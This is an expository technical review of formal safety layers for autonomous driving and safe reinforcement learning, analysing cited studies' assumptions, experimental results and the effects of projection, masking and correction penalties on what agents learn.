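Wang and Althoff claim safety for an infinite time horizon and in arbitrary traffic situations. The infinite-horizon claim follows mathematically from the condition on the end of each plan and the induction over planning cycles. No experiment could confirm it, and their simulated scenes last 40 seconds each. The guarantee has no fixed time limit, but it holds only as long as the premises do and the emergency planner can brake as the safe-distance formula assumes.

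The claim about arbitrary traffic goes further than the evidence. All the experiments use the highD dataset, which drones recorded at six places on German motorways with two or three lanes. The dataset covers 16.5 hours of traffic and more than 45,000 kilometres of driving, but it contains no junctions.

The approach may well work on other road layouts, since neither the prediction nor the search for corridors depends on a particular one. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* also reports tests of a related technique in critical urban scenes. But Wang and Althoff's end condition relies on braking within a lane, so the layer would need something like Krasowski and colleagues' conflict zones before its guarantee could apply at junctions.

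### What the layer does not promise

Even when all the premises hold for the ego vehicle and its equipment, other drivers can hit it. When Wang and Althoff tested the safety layer with random actions, 11.51% of the 2,816 scenes ended in a collision caused by another vehicle. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and could not react to the ego vehicle, so this rate is not an estimate of the risk on real roads.

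The safety guarantee does not cover progress either, since a car that stays parked satisfies it. In the same test, the ego vehicle reached its goal in only 23.79% of the scenes and ran out of time in 47.09%. Poor driving is unsurprising when actions are random, but even a trained policy is not guaranteed to reach its goal.

Comfort depends mostly on the policy, because the layer stays as close as it can to what the policy proposes. The optimiser limits jerk to 10 m/s³, but a policy that repeatedly accelerates and brakes can still pass the check if the road is clear.

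Finally, legal safety in this sense does not require obeying every traffic law. The layer checks for collisions, road boundaries and safe distances, but not the posted speed limit. Wang and Althoff cap the ego vehicle's speed at 65 m/s (234 km/h). A car could also brake hard for no reason and still meet the standard if the driver behind failed to keep a safe distance, though a court might disagree.

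Krasowski uses "legal safety" more broadly, to include compliance with traffic rules, and expects that vehicles without it will probably not be certified. Engineers can add such rules to a reachability layer. For example, *SanDRA* uses model checking, an automated test of logical rules, to restrict the ego vehicle's reachable set to motions that satisfy selected traffic rules. Krasowski has also developed a learning agent for ships that always follows the formalised collision-avoidance rules for the open sea, in training and in use. But ships move more slowly than cars and have far fewer traffic rules.

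## What happens when the assumptions fail?

The assumptions fail when drivers speed, sensors misjudge distances or maps leave out cycle lanes. When such a failure shows up in the measurements, the layer can widen its prediction, though sometimes too late to prevent a collision. It cannot react to a road user whom the sensors miss altogether.

### How often traffic exceeded the limits

Koschi and Althoff counted how often real traffic exceeded the limits they had assumed on the four drives in March 2019. The 17-kilometre route included urban and rural roads with speed limits from 30 to 100 km/h. Over 29,818 planning cycles, the software predicted 90,779 motor vehicles, 15,650 pedestrians and 4,770 cyclists. These must be counts of predictions, not different road users, because 90,779 different vehicles in three and a half hours would mean about seven new ones every second. A few badly measured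 pedestrians could therefore account for many of the violations.

The table shows how often the software had to loosen or drop an assumption.

| Assumption | Road user | Starting limit | Average limit after loosening | Share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum acceleration | Motor vehicles | 8.0 m/s² | 9.5 m/s² | 0.03% |
| Maximum acceleration | Cyclists | 3.5 m/s² | 4.57 m/s² | 0.59% |
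| Maximum acceleration | Pedestrians | 1.0 m/s² | 2.18 m/s² | 6.91% |
| Maximum speed | Pedestrians | 2.0 m/s | 3.39 m/s | 5.83% |
| Speeding | Motor vehicles | 1.2 times the speed limit | 1.43 times the speed limit | 0.21% |
| No reversing | Motor vehicles | – | Dropped | 2.01% |
| Stays on permitted roads and lanes | Motor vehicles | – | Dropped | 2.27% |
| Stays on permitted roads and lanes | Cyclists | – | Dropped | 31.07% |

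Koschi and Althoff attribute most of these violations to measurement error or missing map data, and the rest to road users who did break the limits. They do not give a breakdown, but some of the extreme values support their explanation. The highest acceleration limit for a motor vehicle was 15.14 m/s², including a margin of 0.5 m/s², so the software had measured about 14.6 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. Missing cycle lanes in the map probably explain more of the 31.07% figure for cyclists than reckless cycling does.

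They also consider the starting limits reasonable because loosening raised the averages only slightly. This is fair for cars and cyclists, but the average acceleration limit for pedestrians more than doubled. Anyone who breaks into a run can exceed 1 m/s², and Koschi and Althoff had already used 2 m/s² in their car-park test.

In earlier checks, the predicted areas contained the recorded paths of all 1,074 vehicles and all 400 pedestrians. The road test does not contradict this, because a single measurement can exceed a limit while the road user stays inside the predicted area. Suppose the sensors measure a steadily walking pedestrian's speed twice, 0.1 seconds apart, and the two readings are wrong by 0.1 m/s in opposite directions. The apparent acceleration is then 2 m/s², twice the limit. The recordings are better evidence than the drives of how people move, but a system in a car has to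 cope with conditions like those in the drives. Koschi and Althoff reported the violations of each limit during the drives but not how often a road user left the predicted area.

The drives also did not test whether the car would have stayed safe, because the BMW never followed the planned trajectories. The authorities had not yet approved automated driving with this system, so the researchers planned the trajectories afterwards from the recorded data. In all but a few situations, the planner found one that avoided every predicted area. This shows that safe plans usually existed from the states the car was in, but it does not show where following them would have led.

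### How the prediction loosens an assumption

At the start of each planning cycle, the software compares the latest measurements of each road user with the assumed limits. If a measurement exceeds a numerical limit, the software raises that limit to the measured value plus a margin, so that a slightly higher reading in the next cycle does not exceed it again. For example, if a car brakes at 9 m/s², its limit rises from 8 to 9.5 m/s², and the radius of its acceleration disc after two seconds grows from 16 to 19 metres.

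Traffic rules have no such scale, so the software drops a rule once someone breaks it. It relaxes the lane rule in stages. If a driver enters an oncoming lane, the prediction includes lanes in both directions. If the driver's behaviour still does not fit, the software stops restricting the prediction to the road. Small measurement errors can make a stationary car appear to roll backwards, so the software drops the ban on reversing only when the measured backward speed exceeds 1 m/s.

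Dropping the road restriction also removes the models for lane following, turning circles, priority and safe distances, which all depend on it. Only the limits on acceleration and top speed remain. After two seconds, a cyclist's acceleration disc has a radius of 7 metres, enough to cover a whole lane on either side. This larger prediction is safer, but it may leave the ego vehicle no free space to drive into.

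Wang and Althoff's layer uses the same mechanism. It adjusts the limits on acceleration and lane following, and ignores the safe-distance rule for a driver as long as it detects that driver breaking the rule.

The software waits for a violation because it cannot predict which driver will commit one, and dropping the rules for everyone would leave too little room to drive. But waiting delays its response. Suppose an oncoming car crosses the centre line 55 metres away, and both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The other driver brakes at once at 8 m/s² and stops after 25 metres, leaving 30 metres for the ego vehicle. Braking equally hard, the ego vehicle needs 25 metres if it starts immediately, but 33 if it responds in the next planning cycle, 0.4 seconds later, so the cars would collide.

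These adjustments work well when a violation develops gradually, such as when a driver goes from 20% to 30% over the speed limit, but they can't recover the distance lost to a sudden violation. So Koschi's dissertation goes too far in claiming that they keep safety from being compromised when others break traffic rules.

### Preparing for rule-breakers

Violations are common enough to matter. During one afternoon's test drive in October 2018, Koschi and his colleagues recorded a truck cutting closely into their lane, a cyclist crossing unexpectedly and a pedestrian jaywalking. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that drivers often speed, change lanes across solid lines, ignore stop signs and run red lights.

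One response is to predict the violation. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), another survey, describes a system that expresses traffic rules in temporal logic and trains a neural network to recognise road users who are likely to break one soon. A safety layer could use such a warning to drop a rule early. The network would not have to be provably reliable, because a missed warning would leave the layer no worse off than it is now. False alarms would make the prediction larger, however, and frequent ones could still bring the vehicle to a halt.

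Another response is to learn each driver's acceleration limits from observed behaviour. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) start with deliberately narrow limits, about 0.2 m/s² along the road and 0.1 m/s² across it. When a driver exceeds these limits, the software widens them to include the new value. The planner computes two trajectories that share their first few steps. One assumes that other drivers keep a constant speed, and the other avoids everywhere they could reach within the learned limits.

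In simulations based on recorded highway traffic, the method averaged 19.3 m/s with no collisions. A version with fixed limits of 3 m/s² also had no collisions but averaged 15.8 m/s. A version that relied only on constant-speed predictions collided in 27.27% of runs, and an older planner in 18.18%. These percentages correspond to 3 and 2 out of 11, so there may have been as few as 11 runs. In that case, the new method could have a true collision rate above 20% and still show no collisions.

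Its guarantee is also weakest when it is most needed, such as when another car brakes hard. For normal driving, the safety theorem requires the learned limits to stay unchanged for longer than the planning horizon, which is four seconds in the experiments. Before the first update, the prediction allows a car to deviate by only about half a metre from constant-speed motion over two seconds, whereas full braking at 8 m/s² would produce a deviation of 16 metres. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the learned limits. Engineers can include worst-case behaviour from the start, but this makes the driving more cautious. Koschi and Althoff's approach also reacts only after a violation, but its wide starting limits make violations much rarer.

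### Random actions in recorded traffic

Wang and Althoff tested their layer with a planner that chose its actions at random. In each of 2,816 recorded motorway scenes, they replaced one car with the ego vehicle, which started in that car's initial state and had to reach a goal based on the car's final state.

| Outcome | Share | Approximate number of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No feasible longitudinal plan at the start | 16.48% | 464 |
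| No feasible lateral plan at the start | 1.13% | 32 |
| Collision caused by another vehicle | 11.51% | 324 |
| Goal reached | 23.79% | 670 |
| Time ran out | 47.09% | 1,326 |

In the roughly 2,320 scenes in which the ego vehicle could start, it never left the road or caused a collision. A random planner contributes nothing to safety, so this is good evidence that the layer and its software work as intended in motorway traffic.

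The collisions caused by others are harder to interpret, because the recorded cars could not react. Suppose the removed car was travelling at 30 m/s with another car 30 metres behind it at the same speed. If the ego vehicle slows to 25 m/s, the car behind closes in at 5 m/s and hits it after six seconds. A human driver would have braked, but the recorded car repeats what its driver did behind the removed car. The layer does not protect against this, because it ignores the car behind the ego vehicle in the same lane.

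Some of the 324 collisions are therefore artefacts of the simulation, and the published figures do not show how many. Random actions probably made such conflicts more frequent, because few real cars speed up and slow down without reason. Recorded drivers also never make room for the ego vehicle to merge, which may add to the timeouts, and never swerve into the next lane when it brakes suddenly, which can make its task easier. Simulated drivers who react would avoid these problems, but the results would then depend on how realistically they behaved.

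Wang and Althoff excluded the 464 scenes without a longitudinal plan, then trained and tested their agents on the remaining 2,352. Excluding these scenes makes sense because the guarantee has not yet begun at their start. However, a car that cuts in can put the ego vehicle in a similar state mid-drive, and tests on the remaining scenes give little evidence of how well it would recover.

### When the last verified plan runs out

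If the ego vehicle reaches the end of its last verified plan without a new one, the emergency planner takes over. It brakes fully if the safe distance (presumably to the car ahead) is violated, and otherwise accelerates fully to get away from the car behind. Wang and Althoff kept this rule simple to make their work easier to reproduce.

The safety proof relies on the vehicle braking fully from the end of the old plan. But a verified plan ends with the safe distance intact, so the emergency rule, as written, would make the vehicle accelerate first.

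How much this matters depends on how often the emergency planner checks the distance. Suppose the ego vehicle is 7 metres behind another car and both are travelling at 20 m/s. With braking limits of 11.5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the safe distance is 6 metres. If the ego vehicle accelerated at 11.5 m/s² for a full 0.4-second cycle, it would be about 6.1 metres behind and travelling at 24.6 m/s, and the safe distance would be more than 16 metres. If the car ahead then braked fully, even an instant response could not prevent a collision. Checking every 0.04 seconds would keep the error below the reaction-time allowance. Wang and Althoff do not report how often the emergency planner took over, so the random-action test provides little evidence about it.

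Other designs rely less on an emergency rule. *SanDRA* gives the example of a motorway plan that ends by handing control to an adaptive cruise controller with its own safety proof. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every driving behaviour must supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its plan, and the software checks that trajectory against worst-case predictions of other traffic.

If another road user breaks an assumption, any stored plan loses its guarantee because the layer verified it against a prediction that turned out to be wrong. By Koschi's definition, the ego vehicle is not responsible for a collision that results from someone else's severe violation, but the collision can still injure its passengers.

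Benciolini, Fink and colleagues (2024) object in *Safe and Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving* that a stored plan does not account for what has just happened. Their planner looks for a new trajectory that is safe in the worst case. If none exists, it chooses the trajectory with the lowest estimated probability of collision.

Benciolini and colleagues compared a new planner with one that stores a fail-safe trajectory. They used a recorded US highway scene in which traffic stopped so suddenly that it broke the prediction's assumptions. The planner with the stored trajectory braked hard in the middle of the lane. The new planner braked and steered to the left, as several human drivers had done in the recording. This shows that the new planner can respond to the changed situation, but not that it is safer, because the study compared only computing time and a score for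 driving efficiency.

Minimising the probability of collision may not be the right aim either. Benciolini and colleagues compare a 40% chance of a collision of 10% severity with a 30% chance of a collision of 20% severity. If the aim is to minimise expected harm, the first option is better (4% against 6%), even though a collision is more likely. They regard the balance between probability and severity as both an ethical and a technical question.

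### Road users the sensors miss

The software can detect that a cycle lane is missing from the map because it detects a cyclist where the map allows none, but a car that the detector misses causes no such contradiction. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a vehicle approaching a stopped car. The tracking software keeps the stopped car in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and after five more misses a crash is unavoidable.

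A detector's misses are rarely independent, and low sun or an unusual vehicle could cause it to miss a car in every image. Missing the car 14 times in a row could therefore be far more likely than the 10⁻¹⁴ probability calculated by assuming a 10% chance of a miss in each image, independently each time. A reachability layer would not help, because once the tracker drops the car, the layer predicts no occupancy for it and can verify a plan that collides with it.

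Recent work on perception and formal verification mostly deals with errors in what the sensors do report. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) estimates bounds on the perception error from data and uses them to compute reachable sets that hold with high confidence rather than certainty. The bounds vary with the system's state, so a large error in one situation does not force the same margin everywhere. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) checks whether a controller stays safe for a limited time under the worst error in a given set. These methods suit errors in position or speed, but if the detector misses a car, there is no measurement to put a margin around.

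A vehicle has to look again to find objects it missed, and *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen et al., 2026) uses the planner to decide where. The system first searches a low-resolution image, then inserts hypothetical objects at different places on the road and tests whether each would change the planned action. It examines, at high resolution, the places where an object would change the action and the detections that the current action depends on. If this changes the action, it repeats the process. These hypothetical objects can be in plain sight of the camera, unlike Koschi and Althoff's phantoms, which are placed at the edge of the field of view.

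Pham Cong and colleagues prove that, for certain braking controllers and for planners that choose from a fixed list of trajectories, the system always chooses the same action as a full high-resolution search if the detector finds the same objects in a cropped image as in the whole one and the crops cover every place that matters. Real images meet these conditions only approximately, and the system does not check them while driving. On three sets of driving images, the actions matched in 97.5% to 98.7% of images, while the system processed only 22% to 27% as many pixels as the full search. Even a system that always matched the full search would make the same decisions as it does when the high-resolution detector misses an object.

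Some missed detections matter far more than others. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates each perception error by how hard the vehicle would have to brake or swerve because of it. Engineers could use these ratings to identify which detection failures a safety layer most needs protection from, but the vehicle cannot use them to detect that it has just missed something.

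## How does the layer change what the agent learns?

The safety guarantee holds for any policy, but a policy that acts at random rarely reaches its destination. Developers therefore train the policy, and they have to decide whether to run the layer during training. Doing so changes the agent's experience because the car may execute a different action from the one the agent proposed, and the reward depends on what the car did.

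### Lane changes behind a mask

In their 2020 lane-changing study, Krasowski and colleagues trained two agents with the layer, which masks unverified manoeuvres, and two without it. In each pair, one agent used a feed-forward network and the other used a recurrent network, which can remember earlier observations. All four learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that changes the policy in small, limited steps. Each task covered about 12 seconds of recorded traffic, and the agent had to drive from a recorded car's first position to its last.

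The protected agents needed about one million training steps and the unprotected ones three million, although each protected step took much longer to compute. At first, the unprotected agents changed lanes about five times per scene, while the protected ones did so about once because the mask limited their choices. Both groups eventually settled at about one lane change every five scenes.

In the test scenes, the unprotected agents caused collisions in about 1% of cases and reached the goal in 95.0% (recurrent) and 97.1% (feed-forward). The protected agents caused no collisions but reached the goal in only 87.5% and 75.4%, respectively. All four agents drove at almost the same average speed as the human drivers they replaced, so the protected agents probably missed goals because they could not change lanes in time.

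Two further tests separate the layer's effect on driving from its effect on learning. In the first, Krasowski and colleagues switched off the layer for agents that had trained with it, and these agents collided in 23% (recurrent) and 27% (feed-forward) of scenes. During training, they had never experienced a dangerous situation or the penalty that follows, so they had not learned to avoid such situations.

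Second, the researchers added the layer to the agents that had trained without it. These agents caused no collisions and reached the goal in 87% of scenes, as often as the better of the agents trained with the layer. Most of the drop from 95% or more therefore comes from the layer's caution during driving. Training with the layer took fewer steps but did not produce a better driver. The feed-forward agent trained with the layer did worse than the one that had it added afterward, but this difference may be chance because there was only one agent of each kind.

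### Continuous control and a penalty for corrections

Wang (2022) tested the barrier-function layer, which acts every 0.04 seconds, with trained agents. The tasks came from 3,000 recorded motorway scenes of 40 seconds each, with 30% reserved for testing. An agent earned 1,000 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for colliding or leaving the road.

One agent trained without the layer and one with it. A third trained with the layer and also lost points for every correction:

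50 × |change in turning rate| / maximum turning rate + 50 × |change in acceleration| / maximum acceleration.

If the layer changes the acceleration by a tenth of its maximum, the agent loses 5 points. After 200 such corrections, or eight seconds of driving, it has lost as much as it would gain by reaching the goal.

Wang tested the agents on recorded traffic and in SUMO, a traffic simulator in which other vehicles react to the ego vehicle.

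| Training | Layer in the test | Collisions, recorded | Goal reached, recorded | Collisions, SUMO | Goal reached, SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without layer | Off | 3.07% | 83.36% | 0.89% | 88.01% |
| With layer | On | 0% | 93.22% | 0% | 68.78% |
| With layer | Off | 29.27% | 47.74% | 4.49% | 35.33% |
| With layer and penalty | On | 0% | 88.11% | 0% | 82.42% |
| With layer and penalty | Off | 4.33% | 89.95% | 0.77% | 81.75% |

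On recorded traffic, the protected agent was safer and reached the goal more often than the unprotected one. Wang suggests that learning to reach the goal is easier when the agent doesn't also have to learn to avoid danger. In SUMO, however, the protected agent reached the goal much less often than the unprotected one. The abstract's claim that a protected agent reaches the goal as often as an unprotected one therefore holds only for the recorded traffic.

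The agent's steering may explain part of this difference. When the layer was turned off, the agent trained with it left the road in 18.85% of the recorded scenes and 34.16% of the simulated ones, compared with less than 1% of either for the agent trained without it. The agent trained with the layer had apparently learned to rely on it for lane keeping. That habit could work well in traffic similar to the training scenes and badly elsewhere.

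The penalty largely removed this dependence. Without the layer, the penalised agent collided about as often as the agent trained without it, and it rarely left the road. The penalty lowered the success rate on recorded traffic by about five percentage points and raised it in SUMO by almost 14 points. Wang trained only one agent of each kind, so differences of a few points may not be reliable, but the rise in collisions from zero to 29% is too large to dismiss.

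A policy that depends on the layer has the same formal guarantee but no longer serves as a second safeguard. If another driver brakes harder than the layer assumes, a policy that relies on corrections probably won't leave enough room, though one that has learned to keep its distance may.

### Learning whole trajectories

Wang and Althoff (2023) had a harder learning problem because their agent outputs about a hundred numbers at once. The agent also has to learn how its vehicle model responds, and that model is more complicated than the others they tried. Without the layer, the agent almost always crashed or left the road before reaching a goal during the first third of training, so it received little except penalties and had little to learn from.

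With the layer, the agent never caused a collision or left the road during training, and it converged much faster. Both results held with a simple reward for the final outcome and with a more detailed one that also rewarded progress.

The evidence is learning curves from the training scenes. Wang and Althoff published no success rates for the trained agents in the test scenes and did not switch the layer off after training. Their claim that the layer does not impair the agent's performance is therefore plausible but less well supported than their claim about faster learning. Their reward contains no penalty for corrections, so given the earlier results, the agent would probably drive badly without the layer.

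### Many proposals, one executed action

Suppose the layer in the single-lane highway scene permits a constant acceleration of at most −2.3 m/s². Proposals of 0, 2 and 8 m/s² then all lead to the same braking, next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They point out that several earlier studies had noticed its effects on learning but had not analysed them for the case where the layer is part of the environment.

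In the example, the executed acceleration is the smaller of the proposal u and −2.3 m/s². A small change in u changes the executed action by the same amount when u is below this limit, but has no effect on it when u is above the limit. An agent that proposes 2 m/s² therefore gets no indication that 1 m/s² would be closer to a useful action.

PPO explores by drawing proposals at random from a distribution, which helps only if some of them fall on the safe side of the limit. If the distribution is a bell curve centred on −2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², about 38% of the proposals are below the limit, and the agent can compare their outcomes. If it is centred on 2 m/s², only about one proposal in 100,000 is below the limit. Nearly every proposal then has the same expected outcome, so any differences the agent sees are noise.

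Aliasing can also make PPO credit the wrong action. PPO compares the outcome of an action with the outcome predicted for that state, and the difference is called the advantage. If the advantage is positive, PPO makes the proposed action more likely. Suppose the agent proposes an acceleration of 8 m/s², the layer changes this to −2.3 m/s², and the drive goes better than predicted. PPO then makes the 8 m/s² proposal more likely, although the braking led to the good outcome. This does no harm while the layer is active. Without the layer, the car accelerates towards the vehicle ahead, which helps to explain the collisions after Wang removed it.

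With several inputs, projection loses only part of the information. Suppose two inputs are safe if u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. The proposals (1, 1) and (2, 2) both become (0.5, 0.5). If the agent changes its proposal by (δ₁, δ₂), the executed action changes by

((δ₁ − δ₂)/2, (δ₂ − δ₁)/2).

Raising both inputs by 0.1 doesn't change the layer's output, but raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes the output by the same amounts. The layer removes changes at right angles to the boundary. Where two boundaries meet, it can remove changes in both dimensions.

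Wang and Althoff's layer adjusts the agent's proposed steering in almost every planning cycle, even when the road is clear. Each plan has to end with the car aligned with the lane and its steering straight and steady, and a network that outputs continuous numbers almost never meets these three conditions exactly. The adjustment may be tiny, but it removes three of the 50 directions in which the agent could vary its steering inputs.

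The car also drives only the first ten of the 50 steps before it replans. The other 40 affect the drive mainly by changing how the layer corrects the first ten or which corridor it tries first. The agent must learn from the reward alone which of its hundred numbers matter.

### Part of the environment or part of the policy?

A developer can treat the layer as part of the environment or as the last stage of the policy. In the first case, the learning algorithm records the proposed action and receives no information about the correction. In the second, it uses the executed action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way, because every policy behind the layer produces some safe behaviour, and a policy can produce any safe behaviour by proposing it directly. The proof assumes that the safe actions form a convex set, so that each proposal has only one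 closest safe action.

For some algorithms, even the individual learning steps are identical. Markgraf and colleagues prove this for methods that draw proposals at random and calculate the advantage from rewards and the estimated values of the states visited. Those quantities do not depend on which of the two actions the software records. Wang and Althoff use PPO with this kind of advantage estimate, but the proof does not cover PPO, which also limits how far the probability of an action can change in one update. If the software calculates that probability for the proposal in both cases, the same argument should apply.

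The choice does matter for methods whose policy outputs a single action for each state. These methods use a second network, the critic, to estimate the return for each action, and they adjust the policy in the direction that increases this estimate.

If the layer is part of the environment, a perfect critic assigns the same value to all proposals that lead to the same safe action, so its gradient across those proposals is zero and gives the policy no guidance. A real critic makes errors, which can leave a nonzero gradient that helps the policy move away from those proposals. If the layer is part of the policy, the algorithm calculates how the executed action responds to changes in the proposal, and this response is always zero perpendicular to the boundary.

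Markgraf and colleagues compared the two approaches on four simulated tasks using TD3, an algorithm of this kind. They also tried three remedies. The first subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. The second adds the squared correction directly to the policy's loss. The third trains another critic to predict future penalties. The table gives the average return for the best of four penalty weights (higher is better).

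| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, added loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Stabilising a drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Avoiding obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Managing a building's energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

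Without a remedy, treating the layer as part of the policy gave clearly worse results than treating it as part of the environment in three of the four tasks, partly because some training runs never converged. With the better of the two remedies, it matched or beat the environment approach in statistical tests but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. For a planner trained with PPO, there seems little reason to spend the extra time, because treating the layer as part of the environment is simpler and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged.

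### When a penalty helps and when it hurts

A penalty restores the missing information about which way the agent should adjust its proposal, because it grows as the proposal moves further from the safe set. In the highway example, proposals of 2 and 8 m/s² still lead to the same braking, but the 8 m/s² proposal now receives a larger penalty.

The penalty also changes the agent's objective. In the obstacle task, an obstacle always stands between the start and the goal, so the best safe actions usually lie on the boundary of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues trained a second algorithm, A2C, which draws its proposals at random as PPO does. Its average return in this task was −19.5 without a penalty, −22.0 with a penalty weight of 0.1, and −56.1 with a weight of 2. The heavier penalty also raised the number of corrections from 57 to 100 per episode.

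In the pendulum task, safety and performance align because a pendulum close to upright is both safe and well balanced. A weight of 0.5 reduced A2C's corrections from 170 per episode to fewer than one and raised its return from −177 to −25. But with a weight of 2, the return was only −156.

Motorway driving probably lies between these cases. Keeping a good distance is safe and useful most of the time, but a car has to drive close to the limit to merge into a small gap or pass slower traffic. A developer would have to tune the penalty's weight for this, and Wang's mixed results suggest that the best weight also depends on the traffic.

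A loss on the current correction can push a proposal only as far as the edge of the safe set. A penalty in the reward also covers corrections later in the drive, so the agent can learn to slow down early and avoid situations that would require them. For a vehicle, learning to avoid these situations is probably more useful than learning to propose actions at the edge of the safe set.

### Following the gradient through the layer

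Some algorithms do not estimate from trial and error how an action affects the reward. They use a simulator whose equations a computer can differentiate, and calculate the effect directly. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combined such an algorithm, called SHAC, with safety layers. By the chain rule, the effect of a proposal on the reward is

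effect of the executed action on the reward × effect of the proposal on the executed action.

With projection, the second factor is zero in the direction of the correction. If the action is a single number, the whole product is zero, and the policy can remain stuck indefinitely. The pendulum task has a single-number action, and two of ten training runs failed to converge with projection, compared with one of ten without a safety layer. In the drone task, the average return fell from −157 to −333.

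Walter and colleagues then added the squared size of the correction to the loss, which is similar to one of the remedies above. Performance recovered to about the same level as in training without a layer, although one pendulum run still failed.

This method would be difficult to apply to Wang and Althoff's layer. A computer can usually differentiate the solutions to the layer's two optimisation problems, but not the choice between corridors, because a small change in the proposal's final position can switch the car from the gap ahead of another vehicle to the gap behind it. When the layer falls back on the previous plan, the proposal has no effect. The traffic simulation would also have to be differentiable.

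### Masking, projection and replacement

Masking avoids wrong credit because the car executes the action that the policy chose. Krasowski and colleagues argue that a mask therefore leaves PPO's objective and its gradient unchanged. This holds only if the software uses the probabilities as rescaled by the mask. In the earlier example, the mask turned probabilities of 0.5 (unsafe), 0.3 and 0.2 into 0, 0.6 and 0.4. If an update changes the original values to 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32, the masked values stay the same and the agent behaves exactly as before. Software that used the original values would calculate that the first safe manoeuvre had become 60% more likely.

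For continuous actions, Walter and colleagues tested a ray mask, which shrinks the full range of actions towards the centre of the safe set. If actions can range from −1 to 1 but only those from −0.5 to 0.5 are safe, a proposal of 1 becomes 0.5 and a proposal of 0.8 becomes 0.4. Different proposals still produce different actions, so the agent always gets some guidance. But the mask also changes proposals that were already safe, turning 0.4 into 0.2, and in this example it halves the effect of every change the agent makes to its proposal.

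The table compares average returns under the ray mask and projection for three algorithms. Each combination had ten training runs, and the averages leave out runs that did not converge. SAC is another widely used algorithm that draws its actions at random.

| Task | Algorithm | No layer | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PPO | −596 | −10 | −12 |
| Pendulum | SAC | −14 | −1,083 | −424 |
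| Pendulum | SHAC | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Drone | PPO | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |
| Drone | SAC | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
| Drone | SHAC | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| Energy | PPO | −2,739 | −2,293 | −339,006 |
| Energy | SAC | −5,225 | −150,179 | −1,843 |
| Energy | SHAC | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |

Neither method is better in every case, and the same layer can improve one algorithm's results while making another's much worse. Projection improved PPO's results in all three tasks, which is encouraging for Wang and Althoff's combination of the two. However, none of the tasks involves driving. Walter and colleagues also tuned the algorithms' settings only for training without a layer, so some of the worst results might improve with settings chosen for the layer.

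The highway studies allow only a loose comparison between masking and projection. Wang lists a success rate of 85.7% for the masked lane-changing agent and 93.22% for the agent with continuous actions. The collision rate Wang lists for the masked agent without its layer is 23%, the same as in the 2020 study, so Wang probably took the masked agent's figures from that study instead of repeating the test. The scenes in that study were much shorter.

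With action replacement, the substitute may not depend on the proposal. If the layer responds to every unsafe proposal with full braking, all unsafe proposals in a given state have the same outcome, so the agent can't learn from them which way to change its proposal. However, the outcome changes sharply at the boundary between safe and unsafe proposals. In the highway example, a proposal of −2.4 m/s² is safe and leads to gentle braking, while a proposal of −2.2 m/s² leads to an emergency stop. If emergency stops lower the agent's return, it has an incentive to stay on the safe side even without a separate penalty. Projection doesn't create this incentive, because the two proposals lead to almost the same action.

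### Should the layer run during training?

The 2020 lane-changing study suggests that developers could train without the layer and add it afterwards. Kochdumper and colleagues did this with continuous actions, and the layer slightly increased the number of scenes in which the agent reached its goal.

Walter and colleagues warn that an agent trained without protection may come to rely on unsafe actions. If the layer later forbids them, the agent may have no good alternative. An agent that always merges into very small gaps, for example, may never have learned to slow down and wait for a larger one. This risk was probably small in the lane-changing study, where a conventional planner shaped each manoeuvre and the agent had only three choices.

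An agent that outputs whole trajectories learns slowly at first without the layer, which is a strong reason to train it with the layer on. The main concern is then that the agent will come to depend on the layer, and the best-supported remedy so far is a modest penalty for corrections. Developers can check whether the penalty has worked by switching off the layer in simulation, as Wang did.

### Can the agent still find the best safe policy?

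Aliasing can slow learning, but it need not limit what the agent can eventually achieve, as *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves for an ideal filter.

They begin with the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure for ever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in that set. A perfect filter f meets two conditions for every state s in the set:

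- f(s, a) is a safe action for every proposal a;
- f(s, a) = a if a is already safe.

The theorem has three conclusions about an agent that trains behind such a filter. The agent never fails during training. Its learning algorithm converges if it is certain to converge on ordinary problems of this type. And if the agent's policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, that policy with the same filter comes within ε of the best return any safe policy could achieve.

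The third claim follows from comparing the two sets of policies. The filter makes every policy safe, so no filtered policy can do better than the best safe policy. The filter also leaves the best safe policy unchanged, so the filtered agent can still use it. In experiments on simulated robot tasks, Oh and colleagues found that filtered agents had no safety violations during training and ended up performing as well as or better than unfiltered agents.

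The theorem also requires bounded rewards, an agent that starts in the safe set, an environment whose rules do not change over time, and a filter that depends only on the current state and the proposal. Wang and Althoff's rewards are bounded, but their layer only partly meets the other conditions.

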